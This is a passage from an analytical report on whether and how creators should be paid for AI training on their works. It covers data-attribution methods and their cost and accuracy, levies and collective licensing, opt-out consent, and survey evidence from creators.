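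They also tested pictures that didn't draw on any of the four painters in particular, and the shares came out nearly equal. They regard this as a sign of fairness. But the shares always add up to the whole fee, so the painters would divide the full amount even for a picture that none of them had influenced. A working scheme would need a rule for sending that money elsewhere.

### Cost and reliability on large models

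Three works can form eight combinations, counting the empty one. Twenty can form more than a million, and for 200 million the number of combinations has about 60 million digits. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners. They warn that shares would be minimal and possibly noisy for very small sources, a group that includes most individual creators.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a shortcut that samples random orders of the works and stops adding them once further ones make hardly any difference, which treats the remaining works as contributing nothing. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) adds up each document's contribution while the model trains, which avoids retraining. But *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that this method needs the test material before training starts, so a developer would have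 to decide what counts as a valuable answer before any customer had asked a question.

Influence functions need less computing, though still a lot. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that scoring 5,000 documents took 22 to 39 hours on one A100, a chip common in data centres, and that the time grew roughly in line with the number of documents. At that rate, 200 million documents would take 100 to 180 years on one chip, or four to seven days on 10,000 chips. The jobs did some work that a payment scheme would not need, and newer software uses less memory. For a model with about 3 billion weights, *dattri-LLM* (2026) needs roughly a fifth of the memory of one rival program, though the largest commercial models are far bigger. A large developer might be able to afford a yearly estimate from a sample of answers, but could not afford a separate estimate for every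 answer.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of influence functions on small language models. The researchers removed all sentences with a certain property, such as those linking Paris with France, from the training text and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model knew the fact, the fact must have come from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

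On average the methods gave relevant text higher scores, but the results varied widely. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For facts the highest share was 35 per cent, and for a model trained on Wikipedia it was 26 per cent. Often the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. A keyword search matched or beat the best method on two of the four grammatical patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes like these could lead to unfair compensation. They trained each model only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so results might be better or worse for larger models.

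Different attribution methods also give different answers. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on three practical tasks and found that none was best at all three. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A developer would prefer a method that credits text it got free, while a publisher would prefer one that credits its own archive.

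Even a neutral auditor with a fixed method may not be enough to protect authors' payments. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors would be paid. They then trained the model further on those 15 while making it partly unlearn the five free ones. This made the model rely more on the paid books, but it reduced the authors' payments because the scoring methods tested give more credit to text the model has learned less well. The authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 under one method and to 60 under another, although an AI judge still recognised their styles in the model's output.

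The manipulation reduced the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of the authors' books from 68 to 48 per cent, which no company would accept in a product. A milder version kept accuracy at 58 per cent and still cut the authors' pay by a third under the first method. The experiment shows that a company could pay authors less by making ordinary adjustments to its model, but no one has tested whether this would work on a large commercial model without damaging its performance.

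For now, these methods are better suited to comparing a few large bodies of work than to paying individuals. An auditor could estimate how much news, fiction, reference works and code each contribute, and collecting societies could divide each class's share by simpler rules.

### Creators, publishers and labels

In March 2026 the European Parliament described unlicensed AI training as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, agrees that creators should share in the value of AI. But her paper *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, posted on 16 October 2026, warns that stronger copyright may benefit only the publishers, record labels and film studios that hold it, "while leaving creators themselves with little or nothing" (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*).

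Her argument depends on a distinction between copyright, which a company can buy, and a human right that belongs to authors. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects authors' interests in their works. A publisher that has bought the copyright to a book is not its author, so if it relies on creators' human rights to demand a licence fee, it should have to show what creators will get from that fee.

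According to *Remuneration for AI Training*, German and Dutch courts read unclear contracts in the author's favour, so an old contract may not cover AI training. German law also entitles authors to separate payment if a publisher starts using their work in a way that was unknown when they signed. But freelance journalists rarely have the bargaining power to keep their rights, and many fear that publishers will stop hiring them if they ask for more. Employees may never have owned the copyright in their work. The chapter predicts that most of the money from training licences will stay with large media companies.

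Streaming is a discouraging precedent. *Author remuneration in the streaming age* (2025) finds that its growing revenue often doesn't benefit creators. American law fixes creators' shares for internet radio, and the case for doing so is stronger for AI, where a creator may not know about the deal.

Izyumenko finds a weakness in each of two remedies, a general levy on AI to support culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. A levy that pays for theatres and film festivals may do nothing for a translator whose books trained the model. A personal payment would reach the translator, but it may amount to only a few euros, and publishers could lower their advances to offset it.

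Infojustice describes a proposal by the law professor Christophe Geiger to replace the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment that goes directly to authors. Gervais (2024), in a white paper for a songwriters' campaign, proposes a right to payment that belongs first to the human creator, who can then assign it to a collecting society. A publisher could demand this right as a condition of the contract unless the law limited who could receive it.

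Payment can also lead some creators to lose their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an image platform that sells both photographers' pictures and AI pictures trained on them. In the model, a platform that pays nothing for training has to keep a weaker photographer's sales high enough that she doesn't leave and take her pictures with her. If she gets a share of the AI revenue, the platform can raise the price of photographs until she sells none, and she will still stay because she earns more overall. Dividing the money according to the quality of each creator's work gives more to the better photographer, and if the weaker one's pictures add very little, her share may be too small to keep her on the platform.

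The result depends on her being able to withdraw her pictures, which is realistic on a platform but not for copies already on the open web. If a developer can train on those copies without her consent, she has no bargaining power to begin with, so a payment would not reduce it. But the model still shows that higher payments to creators don't prove that their trade is surviving.

### Spending the money together

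Supporters of a levy can reply that it shouldn't be judged by the €60 a year each creator would get, because creators could pool the money. The €180 million in the example would pay for 18,000 grants of €10,000. Five per cent of it, €9 million, would employ a hundred lawyers, auditors and negotiators at €90,000 each to audit datasets, bring test cases as GEMA did, and bargain for people who would never get an offer alone.

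*Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben) proposes a levy to finance social and cultural funds for authors, so that the money reaches them without passing through their publishers. In June 2026 the Dutch Council for Culture, which advises the government, recommended a levy for creators and the cultural sector, with collecting societies paying out the money (Gore-Langton 2026, *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say*).

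Pooling removes the need to calculate what each poem added to a model, but it creates a political problem. Grants would reach at most 18,000 of the three million authors in the example, probably those who are good at writing applications, and the rest would have given up their €60. A bargaining body would be easier to justify, since everyone could benefit from a better contract, but only if the authors could vote on its leaders and aims. If creators had also lost the right to refuse training, the body could bargain over little except the rate.

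### Data that would settle the amounts

The price of training could become much clearer if companies reported separate figures for training, live access and past claims. They could give these figures in confidence to a competition authority or a rate-setting board, which could publish averages. Publishers and labels would also have to report how much of each deal they passed on to creators, and royalty statements could confirm those amounts.

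Estimating a levy also requires AI companies' revenue from model access in each country and the number of people who would claim. Tax authorities could ask the companies for the revenue figures, including revenue from models built into other products. Collecting societies could find out the number of claimants by running a trial registration in one country, for a trade such as literary translation, and comparing the claims with a random sample of works from a real training set.

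Researchers could measure how much each class of work contributes by training medium-sized models on every combination of six classes, such as news, novels and code. That takes 64 models, and repeating each run would show how much the results vary by chance. Each class's share of the contribution would be exact for those models, but the shares might differ for a much larger model. Creators' losses need separate evidence. For example, researchers could compare earnings before and after generative AI arrived, both in trades it affects heavily and in similar trades it hardly affects.

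## Whether payment can replace the right to refuse

Better data could show how much creators should receive, but not whether payment makes it acceptable to use a work whose maker would have refused. Australia's government now faces that question. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent creators and creative companies, quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying in July that no company should train AI on Australian work without "the artist's control". By October his officials were testing opt-outs, according to leaked slides described in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other trade bodies wrote to him about reports that ministers might also give legal protection to developers that pay into a fund. The Coalition says such schemes would reduce copyright "from an exclusive right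 to a mere entitlement".

### The argument that payment is enough

Copyright law already entitles some people to payment for uses they can't forbid. When a British radio station plays a recording, the performers can claim a fair payment from the recording's owner but can't stop the broadcast, according to the UK government. Australia pays authors and publishers for sales they lose because public libraries stock their books. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), written for The Strategist by the head of Good Ancestors, proposes a similar fund for AI. Developers would buy a permit to train in Australia, and the government would support creators from a separate fund. Australian rightsholders could still opt out, so the plan does not rely on payment alone.

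Lawmakers usually drop the consent requirement when asking everyone is impractical. According to The Guardian's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid* (2025), Meta argued in an American lawsuit that negotiating with hundreds of thousands or millions of authors was "practically impossible". Another argument is that a single image has an infinitesimal effect on a model trained on whole libraries, as the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, observes. It suggests that artists often object to free riding, meaning that developers benefit from their work without paying towards it. Payment would fully answer that objection.

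Supporters of payment also argue that even a small payment may be worth more to artists than a right to refuse that they can't use today. A photographer's refusal does nothing about copies on other people's websites, and most artists who could turn on a blocking switch have not done so.

Each of these arguments has a weakness. Performers heard on the radio agreed to make the recording, and a library's readers read the author's own book with the author's name on it. Training serves a different purpose, which most authors could not have foreseen when they published. A right that is hard to use can be made easier, and it has some value even to people who never use it, because a developer that needs permission has to offer a price.

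The small size of each novelist's contribution is no reason to overrule the few who refuse, because the developer can skip their books and lose almost nothing. If most novelists refuse, the developer loses most recent fiction, which is not a trivial contribution. A supporter of compulsory payment would then have to argue that the public needs the model enough to override all of those refusals.

### The argument that it isn't

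Some creators object to AI training on their work regardless of the price. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that most would rather refuse consent, for professional and ethical reasons that go beyond pay. Other writers give similar reasons. In *A Brave New World?*, a report on a 2024 survey by the British authors' society ALCS, one respondent called the right to refuse "more important to me than payment", and another wondered whether taking the money would mean condoning something they strongly disagreed with. For these writers, payment may make things worse by making them participants in a use they oppose.

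*AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophy paper by Trystan Goetze, argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. One reason it gives, in a passage quoted by the education and technology writer Downes, is that developers who don't ask permission are "treating the artist merely as a means". Human illustrators also learn from one another's pictures without asking, but Goetze says the difference is that image generators have forced large numbers of artists out of work and human borrowing has not. If the wrong lies in the lost work, enough money could in principle repair it, so only the complaint about not being asked supports a right to refuse.

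That complaint needs more support, since authors have never had a right to be asked about every use of their work. A novelist can't stop a critic from quoting her book or a rival from studying how she builds a plot. Anyone defending a right to refuse must explain why training is more like publishing a book than reading it. One plausible answer is that the developer copies the whole book to build a product it sells, sometimes in the novelist's own market.

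Competition from AI is a strong reason to pay creators but a weaker reason to let them refuse. A respondent to the ALCS survey wrote, "I do not want to train AI to take my job". One writer's refusal would not prevent AI from taking that job, because refusal protects a trade only if enough of its members refuse together.

Another objection rests on moral rights, which protect an author's personal link to a work. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, authors can claim authorship and object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation, even after selling the copyright. French law goes further and lets an author withdraw a work from a publisher, provided the author first compensates the publisher. These rules show that lawmakers have not treated a sale as ending the author's interest in the work. They are less useful against training, because training does not show readers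 an altered version of the work. A poet would have a better claim against an AI answer that garbled a poem and attributed it to the poet.

Payment also does not limit what a trained model is used for. A voluntary licence can, but a levy pays the same whether the model writes school exercises or propaganda. Lawmakers can attach conditions to a compulsory licence, as in the American licence for songs, which forbids arrangements that change a song's basic melody or fundamental character. That condition works because people know what a cover version is, but a developer may find new uses for a general model long after training it, and no condition written beforehand would cover them all.

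### Five hard cases

Under a compulsory licence, a novelist who wants no part in AI can decline the payment, but the developer still uses her book. Payment cannot replace refusal for her because, like a conscientious objector in a war, she is asking not to take part, even though her refusal would hardly change the model. The developer would lose only one book by respecting it. Developers can't reliably find every copy, which is the best reason for overruling her, but this justifies excusing honest mistakes rather than ignoring her refusal.

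Nobody can know what an author who died in 1990 would have thought of language models, and her heirs speak for her only in law. Most estates probably have a financial interest that a payment would meet. But a right to refuse still matters to some, because they have instructions from the author or a reputation to protect. Heirs can also disagree, and respondents to the British consultation noted that a work's status is unclear if one co-owner opts out and the others don't. Co-owners can divide a payment more easily than the right to give permission.

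The illustrator gets little from either approach if her problem is that a model imitates her style, because copyright doesn't protect style. Refusing would keep her drawings out of later models, but a model could still learn from her imitators, or a user could upload one of her pictures and ask for more like it. A share of a levy based on her forty drawings would be much less than her losses. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI (Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing* (2024)). The survey had nearly 800 responses, and people who were worried were probably more likely to respond.

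An artist may not hold the right to refuse. *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI* (Pearls and Irritations), by the legal scholar Kathy Bowrey, describes a June deal between American music publishers and Udio that lets users remake music in the styles of particular songwriters. Udio accepted that it needed permission, but from publishers and labels rather than artists. Bowrey adds that such remixes probably would not infringe an artist's moral rights in Australia. She argues for protection outside copyright, such as a right over one's image, voice and likeness.

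A community's traditional songs often have no identifiable author and no copyright, so a copyright levy would pay either nobody or whoever owns the recording. Payment may also fail to resolve the objection if custom reserves a song for certain people or occasions. New Zealand's Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act of 2014 requires many commercial uses of a famous haka to name its composer, Te Rauparaha, and his tribe, but it gives the tribe neither a fee nor a veto. It is not obvious where such a credit would go for a model trained on a thousand recordings. Some communities also want to develop the technology on their own terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, trained its own speech recognition software on recordings of Māori speakers and has declined to sell the recordings to outside companies. These communities need control over recordings and archives, which neither a levy nor an opt-out by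 the copyright owner provides.

A scientist who wants models to read her papers has the opposite problem, since her publisher may opt out against her wishes. Not all academic authors agree with her. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports on more than 850 academic book authors, most of whom did not oppose generative AI but wanted consent, credit and pay as conditions. In 2024 two large academic publishers sold access to papers for AI training without consulting the authors, according to an article reproduced by NYU. A compulsory licence would give the scientist what she wants, because nobody could block the use. So would a law that let authors decide instead of publishers, which would also serve the novelist.

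### Silence as consent

Silence sometimes expresses consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Monday and asks for objections, the people who say nothing have agreed. They know the proposal, can object freely, and can still raise a problem afterwards. The UK government gives a similar example: someone who emails a company probably accepts that it will store and search the email.

A translator whose work is on the web is in a different position. The table compares the EU's opt-out with extended licences on the conditions people usually expect consent to meet.

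| Condition | EU opt-out | Extended collective licence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody has to notify the owner | The society must publicise the licence but needn't write to each owner |
| A real alternative | Refusing is cheap on one's own site but misses copies elsewhere | The owner can leave, then bargain alone or do without the fee |
| A way to withdraw | Affects later collection only | Affects later models only |

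Neither arrangement gives owners enough information, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated that as decisive. A French law let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book's appearance on a public list. In 2016 the Court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only if authors actually receive individual information about the planned use and how to stop it. The public list did not give them this information. Three years later the copyright directive gave extended licences their own legal basis, so societies no longer had to show that silent owners had consented, although silence was no better evidence of consent than before.

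Under European data protection law, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent to the use of personal data, but a company can sometimes use the data without consent if it has a legitimate interest and people can object. Article 4 of the EU copyright directive works in much the same way, because lawmakers permit the use and owners can object. One can defend it as a fair compromise without claiming that the silent owners agreed. Likewise, when a web platform selects the refusal for its customers, their silence doesn't show that they wish to refuse.

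Developers object most strongly to letting owners withdraw their work later. OpenAI told the British government that if owners could opt out at any time, each training run would require new legal reviews in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Retraining an existing model for each objector would be disproportionate. Checking a dataset against a register of opt-outs before the next run is much less demanding, and it gives people who stayed silent out of ignorance a second chance to object.

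Extending a licence to owners who have stayed silent is easier to justify if they did so for lack of time. Screenrights (2025), an Australian collecting society, surveyed members who were open to licensing AI developers and found a gap between their willingness to do it and their resources or ability. It presents an extended licence as a compromise that keeps their autonomy. But the survey covered members of a collecting society, while the licence would also apply to people who never joined one.

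Even explicit consent may not be voluntary. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), some creative workers said they could not refuse if an employer wanted to train on what they produced at work. Bowrey reports that publishers now send Australian authors contracts with clauses resembling American ones that sign over an artist's image, voice and likeness. An author who needs the contract has little choice, so a rule that requires only a signature could allow an arrangement less voluntary than a well-publicised extended licence.

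### Whether a society can vote for its members

A vote can settle matters that members have to decide together, such as the tariff or how to divide the income, but it is a poor substitute for permission from a member who votes no. In the ALCS survey, 6,497 members said they would support a licence for training, 2,324 said they would not, and 4,753 weren't sure. On those figures, if the undecided didn't vote, the licence would pass with 74 per cent, and more than two thousand writers would be treated as consenting even though they had voted no.

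Under the EU's 2014 directive on collecting societies, rightsholders must agree specifically to each kind of right that a society manages for them, and they can withdraw rights with no more than six months' notice. The directive also lets countries restrict members' voting rights according to how long they have belonged or how much money they have received. Such restrictions favour established writers, although beginners may have the most to lose from AI.

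A majority of a society's members can refuse on behalf of the rest, as well as consent. Respondents to the British consultation asked whether a society should be able to opt out for all its members. That would help songwriters who never get round to opting out, but it would also cover scientists who want their work used as widely as possible, including for training. A vote to license or to opt out is defensible as a way of setting the default, as long as each member can choose differently without losing other income. It can't set the default for people outside the society, because they had no vote. An extended licence that covers them has to be justified by how it benefits them and how easily they can leave.

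### What creators say they want

Britain has asked more formally than most countries. From December 2024 to February 2025 the government consulted on four options, with a stated preference for allowing training unless the owner opted out. The UK government's report of March 2026 counts 11,520 responses:

| Option | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 10% |
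| Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | Very low |

*UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the figure for licensing as 88 per cent, apparently from an earlier count that left out emailed responses.

The 3 per cent measures organised opposition, not public opinion. Anyone could respond, most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters, each of which the government recorded separately. Several AI developers also rejected the opt-out, but for the opposite reason. They expected so many owners to use it that the exception would have little value. Above all, none of the four options offered compulsory payment without a right to refuse, so the result doesn't show how many creators would accept payment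 in place of that right.

The UK government had favoured an opt-out copyright exemption for AI, but the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that it "no longer has a preferred option" (Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026)). In October the chair of the Commons culture committee complained to a minister that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intended to take (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

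In a survey by the authors' society ALCS, run in the summer of 2024, 81 per cent also said yes to a different question, whether they would want to be part of a scheme if it could secure compensation where individual licensing was not viable. The question assumes that the writer can't bargain alone and that there will be money. Only 48 per cent of the same people said they would be happy to support ALCS's training licence as described on its website, and 35 per cent weren't sure. Many seem to want a share of the money if the use is going to happen, without being ready to endorse it.

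In the same survey, 91 per cent said that developers should ask their permission, so at least about 72 per cent must have wanted both permission and the scheme. The 81 per cent support for the scheme is therefore not evidence that writers would give up the right to refuse in return for money. ALCS itself told Parliament that the market must rest on "choice not compulsion" (ALCS).

The makeup of the sample also affects the results. ALCS has more than 120,000 members and received 13,574 responses. Some may have come from non-members, because ALCS also promoted the survey on social media, so at most about one member in nine took part. Of the writers who answered, 43 per cent were 65 or older and 4 per cent were under 35. Nearly a third were academics, who were less worried about training than journalists or scriptwriters, and only 134 were translators. All the respondents had some connection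 with ALCS, which collects money for writers, and this probably raised support for a collective scheme.

Other surveys also find that people want both to be asked and to be paid. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 93 per cent of novelists would probably or definitely opt out if they had to, and that 86 per cent of all literary professionals surveyed preferred a rule that developers ask first and pay. Collective licensing was nonetheless the most popular way of arranging this. Fewer novelists may opt out than say they would, but that doubt does not affect the 86 per cent figure, which measures what people prefer rather than what they expect to do.

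In a survey by CLNZ, New Zealand's licensing body for written works, 77 per cent of respondents wanted compensation for past training, but 55 per cent wanted it for future use. Another 30 per cent were unsure about future use or said it would depend on factors including the purpose and whether they could still withhold permission.
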